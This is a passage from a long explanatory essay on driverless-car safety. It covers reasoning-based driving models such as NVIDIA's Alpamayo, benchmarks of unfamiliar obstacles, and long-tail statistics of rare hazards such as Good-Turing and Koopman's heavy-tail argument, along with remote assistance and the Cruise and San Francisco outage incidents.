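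Sykora and colleagues, however, cite work in which models of this kind struggled to outline rare objects even when given the correct name. Nobody supplies that name while the car is driving, so an engineer has to put "beehive" on the list before the car meets one. This brings back part of the original problem, which is that engineers must anticipate rare objects.

### Driving models that reason in words

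A vision-language-action model takes camera images, produces text about them and outputs a path for the car. NVIDIA hopes such a model can work out what to do in a scene unlike any in its training. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would let cars "think through rare scenarios".

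NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first model of the family. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should move right to clear construction barriers.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the path.

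The action expert starts from random numbers and improves them in ten small steps:

a_new = a + 0.1 × v(a, o, r)

The list a contains an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. It starts as random numbers. The network v calculates each correction from the current list, the observations o and the written reasoning r, and after ten corrections the list describes a smooth path.

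NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video clips with labels that link each driving decision to its causes. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and trains it to favor the better ones. The baseline in the table is a model trained on the same clips without reasoning.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Path error in difficult recorded scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
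| Simulated drives that left the road | 17 ± 3 per cent | 11 ± 2 per cent |
| Simulated drives with a close encounter | 4 ± 3 per cent | 3 ± 2 per cent |

The path error is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six paths that the model proposed. This understates the error both models would make on the road, because a car has to pick one path without knowing which will turn out closest. On another set of clips, the most likely path was about 2 metres off on average. The simulation used only 75 scenes, so the difference in drives that left the road is four or five scenes, and the difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error.

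NVIDIA also tested the model in a real car on city streets and reports that the car drove successfully, with the model taking 99 milliseconds to plan. The test shows that the software can run fast enough on the road, but not that it handles unfamiliar objects there.

The larger models in the family are used mainly to train smaller ones that run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents one such model, which has 2 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning only when necessary. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn an image into a path, during which a car at 40 mph covers about 3 metres. Further training in simulation improved its simulated driving by 48.9 per cent. In December, NVIDIA (2026) described how to adapt Alpamayo to guide other mobile robots.

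Results from a much smaller model cast doubt on how much the reasoning contributes. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a model with 68 million parameters that produces no text. It scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator, although Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters. The small model had trained on about seven hours of scenes made for that simulator, which may have helped. Even so, a model can evidently score well there without reasoning in words.

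### Driving models and unseen obstacles

Most driving tests are a poor measure of how models handle unfamiliar objects because developers train and test on similar scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar obstacle in the lane. The table shows the share of routes that five of the seven trained models and a rule-based program completed successfully.

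| Software | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5 per cent | 61.1 per cent |
| SimLingo (language model) | One camera | 79.3 per cent | 55.0 per cent |
| Orion (language model) | Six cameras | 52.0 per cent | 46.0 per cent |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 per cent | 56.7 per cent |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of all objects | 85.0 per cent | 58.0 per cent |
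| Rule-based program | Full simulator data | 97.0 per cent | 95.3 per cent |

The success rate of the seven trained models fell by an average of 22.8 per cent. The rule-based program shows that the routes were solvable, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to cover the new situations, so it didn't have to generalise. Language models did not reliably help, since SimLingo lost almost a third of its successes and Orion did badly even on familiar routes.

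Some of the failures were basic. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. PlanT 2.0 had their exact positions, but its combined score still fell by 69.5 per cent. In another, a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four best models, including TransFuser++, whose lidar could measure the wall, dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero. These models had not learned to stop for a solid barrier, so better object detection would not have been enough.

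All seven are research models, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

### Whether the stated reasoning controls the car

A newer and larger model can fail in a similar way. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 in CARLA scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane. In 58.1 per cent of samples, the planned path ran into the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was there from the model's internal image data, so the model was not making enough use of information it already had.

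They then tested what the planned speed depended on, using recordings that NVIDIA classes as unusual, such as roadworks and dense crowds. Removing the car's recent speed changed the plan about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. The written reasoning had even less influence. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways in simulation, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres.

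KE:SAI traces this dependence on speed to ordinary driving, in which a car's speed in the next few seconds is usually close to its speed now. A model that copies the current speed can therefore score well in training, but it will brake too late when something blocks the road. Tests on recorded drives seldom expose the fault, because human drivers rarely head straight for a stationary obstacle. On ordinary recordings, Alpamayo-1.5's path touched an object in only 2.5 per cent of samples.

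A model may also describe one manoeuvre and perform another. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, examined recorded scenes in which a model's output included a plan to go left or right. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the planned side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA, another driving model, did so in 187 of 202 scenes on a different dataset. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's plan and driving match, since a small move to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right.

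Their experiments with edited text avoid that problem. The researchers rewrote a model's reasoning to call for a different manoeuvre, then let the model plan its path again. For Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and Orion reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that an explanation may be a rationalisation even when a sensible path follows it.

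NVIDIA rewards its models when the stated decision matches the path, and in *Alpamayo-R1* this raised the share of matches from 0.62 to 0.85. Rewarding only good explanations lowered the share to 0.53, so the reward for matching is necessary. But a match does not prove that the text caused the path. Training on explanations could also improve a model's driving even if the explanations it writes while driving have little effect. This would fit both NVIDIA's gains and the results of Manalu and colleagues.

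KE:SAI trains its model to interpret the scene before giving it the car's speed, so the model cannot start out relying on speed as a shortcut.

Cercola and colleagues instead correct the path while the model is producing it. At each step they add a push away from the obstacle:

x_new = x + Δt × v − η∇E

The term v is the model's usual correction, E is a penalty that grows as the path x enters the obstacle, and η sets the strength of the push. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, the unmodified model hit it 13 times and the corrected model never did. At new locations, a version that estimated the position from the model's own image data cut the share from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. The researchers say that reliably triggering the correction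 in unfamiliar surroundings remains an unsolved problem. The results also suggest that the model needed a simple rule about occupied space more than it needed better explanations.

### Generating rare events

Developers can also try to expose driving software to unusual situations before any car encounters them. A learned world model predicts what the sensors will record next from recent recordings and the car's planned actions. Repeating this prediction produces a whole simulated drive in which the car's actions affect what happens next.

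Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can alter a scene by typing a request, moving other road users or changing how the car drives. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

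Sceptics reply that a generated event can only reflect what the generator has learned. For example, *ReSim* (2025) found that models trained only on careful human driving tend to predict safe outcomes even for dangerous actions, because their recordings contain hardly any crashes. If a planner being tested in such a model steered at a parked car, the model could still predict no collision. *ReSim* adds simulated bad driving to the training data to correct this.

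*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) also trains models to predict collisions, and checks whether they then predict too many. On recordings of routine driving, no model compared predicted a false collision in more than 1 per cent of cases. That may be accurate enough to compare two plans, but not to estimate a crash rate, since 10,000 harmless scenes could still produce up to 100 false collisions.

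Waymo answers that most simulators learn only from the developer's own driving, whereas Genie 3 has learned from far more varied videos. Waymo's world model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, so the scene is based on a real event. This is a good reason to expect a wider range of tests, but the model still has to predict the lidar data. If no Waymo car has scanned an elephant, nobody can compare the generated scan with a real one.

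Engineers also have to choose which scenes to generate. One of Waymo's examples, published in February 2026, shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Two months later, Waymo's car drove into the flood in San Antonio. Waymo traced that failure to roads with higher speed limits, so a car could have passed every test in the flooded cul-de-sac and still had the problem.

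## Do new kinds of situation ever run out?

Once Waymo's engineers have programmed the software to stop for water on fast roads, a different hazard may cause the next incident. Whether repairs can make a fleet much safer depends on how many kinds of hazard are left. If there are a few hundred, a large fleet will meet them all within a few years, and its engineers can work through the list. If there are hundreds of thousands, each extremely rare, the engineers will be just as busy, but a typical repair will deal with a situation that would hardly ever have come back, and a different one will cause the next incident.

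Philip Koopman (2018) showed how different the results would be in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer who tests it for a billion miles and fixes everything that turns up.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
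| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about ten times each | About 1 per cent, nearly all of them once |
| After the repairs | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds, the developer makes about a thousand successful repairs and the car improves by 1 per cent. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds together make up a large share of all events. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might then never make cars acceptably safe. Cars would also have to handle new situations and detect when they meet something unexpected. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448, whose process relies on finding unknown hazardous scenarios. With a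 heavy tail, finding enough of them could cost more than any company can afford.

Koopman invented both cases, and his slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can use its own logs to tell which of Koopman's two cases applies. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any would appear in the logs only once. If there were 100,000, about 99 per cent of the surprises logged would be the only one of their kind.

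The Good-Turing estimate uses this difference. It takes its name from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a fleet has recorded n unusual events, and K₁ kinds have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ K₁ / n

To see why, consider that the last of n + 1 events is new exactly when it is a one-off, meaning the only event of its kind among them. If the events are independent, the last is as likely as any other to be a one-off. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected number of one-offs divided by n + 1, and with thousands of events the extra 1 makes almost no difference. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives the exact relation and shows that the estimate becomes accurate in large samples when the tail is heavy.

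Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet records 2,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and that 300 kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next event is a new kind is 300 / 2,000, or 15 per cent. The fleet has an unusual event every 5,000 miles, so it meets a new kind about every 33,000 miles. This rate would be the same even if engineers had perfectly fixed the software for every kind already in the log.

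A single example may not be enough to train a model on, so kinds that have occurred only once or twice matter too. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine learning in small sensing devices, extends the estimate to situations with too few examples. The share of future events from kinds seen exactly once is about 2K₂ / n, where K₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If the invented fleet had encountered 75 kinds twice, this share would be 7.5 per cent. Including kinds never seen, 22.5 per cent of future events would be from kinds the fleet had encountered at most once.

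Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can be unrealistic, as it is for some fleet data. The two Waymo cars that touched the same towed pickup within minutes should count as one encounter. If Waymo logged two, that kind of situation would no longer count as seen once, and the estimate would be too low. Engineers should likewise count a storm as one event, even if it catches several cars.

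### How quickly new kinds become rarer

The estimate describes the fleet today. To predict how the rate will fall, we have to assume something about kinds that nobody has seen. A common assumption is a power law, in which the k-th most frequent kind occurs at a rate per mile of

r(k) = c × k^(−a)

Here c is a constant and a is greater than 1, since otherwise the rates would add up to infinity. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. The rate of unseen kinds follows in three steps:

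1. After m miles, the fleet has probably met every kind that occurs at least once in m miles. These are the kinds up to K = (cm)^(1/a).
2. The remaining rates add up to about c × K^(1−a) / (a − 1), which is the area under the curve beyond K.
3. Substituting K shows that the total falls in proportion to m^(−(1 − 1/a)).

A fleet therefore has to multiply its total miles by 2^(a/(a−1)) to halve the rate at which it meets new kinds of situation. The last column of the table starts from the invented fleet after 10 million miles, when it meets a new kind every 33,000 miles.

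| a | Miles needed to halve the rate | Total miles until a new kind appears only once in a million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times as many | 1.6 billion |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 9 billion |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 270 billion |
| 1.25 | 32 times as many | 243 trillion |

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. At a = 1.25, all the cars in the country would have to record and share the new situations they encounter for about 80 years.

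Ben-Hamou and colleagues also show how to estimate a. Under a power law, the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of kinds seen at all, approaches 1/a as the log grows. If the 300 single occurrences are among 600 kinds, a is about 2. If they are among 375 kinds, a is about 1.25. Their formula for how many new kinds a fleet would find by doubling its miles is

new kinds ≈ K₁ × (2^(1/a) − 1) × a

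This gives 249 new kinds at a = 2 and 278 at a = 1.25. Chance could shift either count by about 16, so another 10 million miles would barely show which forecast was right, even though the two differ greatly in the long run. Both also assume that the power law continues far beyond the logged data. If the number of kinds is finite, the rate of new ones eventually falls much faster.

A growing fleet can meet more new kinds of situation each year even while its cars improve. If a company's annual and total miles both double, it meets fewer new kinds per mile, but the number it meets in a year rises by 41 per cent at a = 2 and by 74 per cent at a = 1.25. In the recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman likewise expects more trouble as robotaxi companies add vehicles and cities. Frequent news reports of strange incidents are therefore weak evidence that the cars are getting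 worse.

### Demonstrating safety by mileage

A developer could ignore the kinds and simply count crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive. They used the same reasoning that requires about 30 million event-free miles to show a rate below one in 10 million. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any mile and R = 1 − F, a car completes n miles without one with probability Rⁿ. Confidence C that the true rate is below F then requires

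C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is roughly 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

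Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To know it to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a developer has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo's taxis had driven nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, so the distance is now achievable. Those miles would count as this proof only if there had been no fatal crashes and if the miles driven with earlier software were still valid evidence.

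When the tail is heavy, the same statistics make it very hard for a company to tell from its totals that a long list of successful repairs has barely reduced the surprise rate. In Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds, a thousand repairs reduced the rate by 1 per cent. Measuring a rate to within 1 per cent takes about 38,000 surprises, or 38 billion miles at one surprise per million miles.

Kalra is more hopeful about learning from real-world driving than about using it to prove safety. In her testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) called real-world driving possibly one of the most important tools for improving autonomous vehicles, especially if the miles are diverse. She added that some policymakers might even allow cars less safe than the average driver if early use made them improve rapidly. How worthwhile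 that would be depends on the tail. Ten times the miles would cut the rate of unseen kinds of situation by 68 per cent at a = 2, but by only 37 per cent at a = 1.25, and other road users would bear the risk in the meantime.

### Attempts to measure the tail

No operator seems to have published an estimate of *a* or the number of kinds of situation its fleet has encountered only once. Waymo has come closest. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules and a language model to search 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual scenes. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. The scenes they kept include animals and furniture on the road, flocks of birds and a falling scooter.

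This measurement comes from a large fleet, but it shows how common unusual scenes are, not how often a new kind appears. Xu and colleagues sort the scenes into 11 broad groups, one of which is "Others", so nobody can count the kinds that occurred only once. The scenes are also less unusual than the percentage suggests, since a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four miles with such scenes.

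The search could also miss the cases that matter most. Its rules use labels from perception software, so a scene the software misread may not match any rule. The search wouldn't select a utility pole in an alley because it is too ordinary, yet Waymo's car drove into one. Koopman's recent essay defines an edge case to include such objects, as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Measuring that kind of rarity requires recording the software's mistakes as well as strange scenes.

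Other researchers use the term "long tail" much more loosely. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a thousand nine-second scenes. To help select them, the researchers ranked conditions and manoeuvres by frequency in an older collection, nuScenes, and treated anything outside the most common 80 per cent as long-tail. Driving at night and changing lanes both qualify. This definition is useful for building a harder test, but a fleet meets such conditions every day.

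*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) comes closer to counting kinds of situation. It divides simulated drives into 113,767 segments and classifies them with a tree of features that engineers wrote in advance. A few combinations of features account for 95.16 per cent of the observed scenarios, while 3,702 possible classes never occurred. This pattern resembles a long tail, although some of the missing classes may be rare only in the simulator. The tree also lists only combinations that somebody has already thought of, so it cannot contain an unforeseen one.

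The count also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into kinds. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort drone recordings of German motorways into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then calculated how many scenes a collection needs for 95 per cent confidence that it contains every known category and one hypothetical new one.

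| Categories | New category in 1 of 1,000 scenes | New category in 1 of 100,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. In the first column of results, that is more than enough with 64 categories but about a third of the number needed with 128, although the recordings are the same. The finer lists include some very rare categories, and most of the wait is for those to appear. In the last column, the new category is so rare that the wait for it determines almost the whole result, which is close to 300,000 scenes for every list. That is 3 divided by the new category's frequency, the same rule that gives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

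Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of scenes with a left lane change, a right lane change and no lane change, so these figures don't describe ordinary motorway traffic. They also ran far fewer simulations than their precision target required, and call the results approximate.

Collecting better data is hard even for a company with a large fleet. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) explains that finding safety-critical events in huge driving logs often takes human reviewers, who can check only part of the material. Event rates estimated from that part need wide margins of error, especially for rare events. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that some of the most useful recordings, such as those of drivers unexpectedly taking over, can come only from customers' cars.

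The standards don't require companies to publish anything either. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 gives no number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Waymo considers how often its engineers still discover new kinds of dangerous scenario, and readers would learn more about rare situations from a yearly figure for that than from any of these studies.

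### Whether the unseen kinds are dangerous

Optimists can reply that most new kinds of situation are harmless. If the hypothetical fleet meets a new kind every 33,000 miles but only one in a thousand leads to an injury, new kinds cause an injury every 33 million miles. American drivers in Waymo's comparison had an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, roughly 125 times as often, so few people would notice the injuries caused by new kinds.

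The Good-Turing argument also works with harm in place of frequency:

harm per mile from unseen kinds ≈ total harm in events whose kind occurred once / miles driven

Suppose three of the 300 single occurrences injured somebody. The estimate would then be 0.3 injuries per million miles, but with only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.9.

Waymo's crash record is stronger evidence for this reply. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate. That total includes crashes in situations that no engineer foresaw, so the tail cannot have caused more than that. A heavy tail limits how much safer repairs can make the cars, but the cars may already be fairly safe when they reach the limit. Koopman assumed an unsafe surprise every million miles, and a car that started with one every 100 million miles would be much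 safer by the time it reached the limit.

Koopman answers that risk matters more than frequency. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million lottery tickets would probably find no million-dollar prize and would conclude that there were none. If the deadliest situations are also among the rarest, a good injury record is little evidence about them, and a company cannot yet use its record of deaths to rule them out, for the reasons that Kalra and Paddock give. This is a fair objection to claims about deaths, but a much weaker one to the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people.

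### Repairs that cover many kinds at once

Koopman's calculation also assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind of situation. If each repair instead fixed 100 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would form 1,000 families, each turning up about once in a billion miles. A billion-mile test would reveal 63 per cent of the families, and after the repairs the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. If each repair fixed 1,000 kinds, there would be only 100 families, and the result would match the easy case.

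So the two sides may disagree about the software even if they agree about the world. Here, two situations are of the same kind if one repair fixes both. A car that treats every solid object as an obstacle needs one repair where a car with a damage score for each class of object may need dozens. This definition also suggests a way to solve Roßberg and colleagues' problem of choosing the number of categories, though engineers would have to test each repair on many related situations to find the boundaries between categories.

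Under the power law, a repair that covers g similarly rare kinds of situation has the same effect as driving g times as many miles. At a = 1.25, repairs that each covered 32 kinds would halve the rate of unseen kinds without more driving. But if repairs then got no broader, halving the rate again would take 32 times as many miles. To keep improving at a steady pace, engineers would need increasingly broad repairs, or models that generalise better.

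Koopman doubts that repairs can be broad enough, because many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but these two scenes combine them differently. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, and a hundred ordinary features can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

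But most of those combinations need no special response. A car should stop for a red light whether or not there is a dog on the pavement and a bin by the kerb. So the number of combinations is a poor guide to the number of repairs needed. Evidence of how widely past repairs have worked would be more useful, and Koopman cites reports that some retraining did not even fix the original problem.

### A world that keeps changing

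All these calculations draw events from a fixed set of kinds, but manufacturers keep introducing new vehicles and cities install new street furniture. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls complete ignorance of a relevant part of the world "ontological uncertainty" and concludes that designers of autonomous systems in an open environment can never completely disregard it. Old logs also become less useful, since a fleet could have recorded every hazard of 2020 several times and still have no data on a vehicle that went on sale last month.

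New kinds of hazard never run out in a changing world, but they become rarer per mile as the fleet grows, provided that the world does not change faster as well. Suppose that 50 new kinds appear each year and last long enough for the fleet to meet them. Even if engineers fix the software after the first encounter with each kind, the fleet will have about 50 first encounters a year in the long run, however large it is. If it drives 100 million miles a year, that is one every 2 million miles. For a fleet ten times as large, it is one every 20 million miles.

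Koopman asks whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, since he thinks catching every one was never the right goal. He judges that this is easily a decade away, if they can do it at all. A company can also make the task harder by expanding to new cities. Koopman's list of local surprises includes parking chairs, which Pittsburgh residents have long put out to reserve spaces on the street. A fleet that has only driven in Phoenix would find them a new kind of object.

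## Is it safe to stop or to ask a human?

A robotaxi that encounters its first parking chair in Pittsburgh does not have to identify the chair's purpose. If the software detects that the car cannot continue, the car can slow down, stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or ask a remote human for advice. A monitor's alarm is useless without one of these responses, and so is a restriction on driving in heavy rain if the rain starts mid-trip.

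### Where a car can safely stop

A minimal risk condition, the stopped state a car tries to reach when it cannot finish its trip, may be less safe than its name suggests. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the SAE standard only requires this state to reduce the risk of a crash. The remaining risk depends on the place, the traffic and what has just happened.

| Situation | Stopping in the lane | Pulling over |
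|---|---|---|
| Strange object on a quiet street | Little danger and a short delay | Little to gain |
| Fault on a motorway | A lorry may hit the car from behind | Much safer if there is a hard shoulder |
| Junction during a power cut | Blocks traffic in several directions | Better, if there is space at the kerb |
| Fire engine approaching | May block the whole street | Clears the way |
| Possible collision with a person | Safest until somebody has looked under the car | May drag or crush the person |

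A car can look up the type of road on its map and measure the traffic around it. Working out what has just happened is much harder, especially after a collision.

### San Francisco, October 2023: a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

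| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has been accelerating towards her and is at about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the next lane |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her in that lane |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking now would prevent contact |
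| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a spinning wheel and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, with the woman largely under its rear |

The first stop was right, though late. The software had lost track of the woman, but it detected something in front of the car, treated it as a possible person and braked. The car then stood still for about a twentieth of a second.

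Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the car's decision to drive on. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. It classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over is often sensible. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel spin. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

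The remote staff saw and heard the collision within seconds, but by then the car was already moving. If it had waited ten seconds, they might have told it to stay put. Koopman recommends a short wait like this after any collision, even if it holds up traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn so much criticism.

A rule against moving after a possible collision with a person until somebody has checked would have covered this crash, along with every other way a person can end up under a car. The car did not need a separate rule for a pedestrian thrown by another vehicle. Some at Cruise called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect software to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact, and they may be right that no engineer would have anticipated this crash.

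The woman survived with serious injuries. Cruise says California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and stopped its public robotaxi service for an extended period.

### How a car asks for help

Early in 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026) told him that its staff can advise a driverless truck but cannot drive it. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can take over a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

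In Waymo's letter to Markey, the company describes an exchange that goes roughly as follows:

1. The car meets an ambiguous scene and sends a request. It may do so even when the software is confident enough to proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free helper who is certified for that type of question. Helpers do not watch the cars between requests.
3. The helper examines the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
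4. The software checks the answer against the current surroundings and follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one example, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before it took the suggested path.
5. The helper returns to the pool and takes the next request.

Waymo says that humans answer its cars' requests for help in seconds on average, and that the software resolves most requests itself before the answer arrives.

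In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises the signal delay between car and helper. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds each way for helpers in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, and May Mobility's worst case is 500. At 25 mph, a car covers about 5.6 metres during a half-second round trip, which would be dangerous if the helper were steering. The delay matters much less when the helper only gives advice, because the car does its own emergency braking. It hardly matters for a stopped car, which is much more likely to lose time waiting for a free helper.

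If the connection fails, Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe even if no helper responds, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can find and reach a safe place without help. The objection is fair, since a car often needs help because it has misunderstood its surroundings.

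Helpers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a helper gave the car incorrect information. The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice. It can do this when the advice conflicts with something the sensors detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is less likely to catch a wrong answer about what a scene means, because it could not interpret the scene on its own.

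Waymo's letter also shows that the industry has not settled the question the Cruise crash raised. Waymo designed its cars to pull over after a collision with or without a helper's confirmation. The cars may have good ways of detecting a person underneath, but Waymo did not describe any in that answer.

### San Francisco, December 2025: a city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and programmed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

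But the cars sometimes asked a helper to confirm that they could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and helpers took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

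The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two for each vehicle. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 64 stops, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check how many of the stops it accounts for. The company attributes only "a subset of cases" to slow answers. It says the 1,593 stops also include cars held up by congestion, other drivers' behaviour and routine traffic, but it does not divide the total by cause. It did not disclose how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited or how many helpers were on duty. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. That could also have delayed requests, but Waymo did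 not mention the network outage in its answer.

The 96 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks. The commission counts a stop only when the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, so many of these cars presumably drove on after a helper had answered. Waymo notes that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary. The percentage also doesn't reflect how long the stops lasted, so it would include a car that blocked a bus for half an hour and then drove away.

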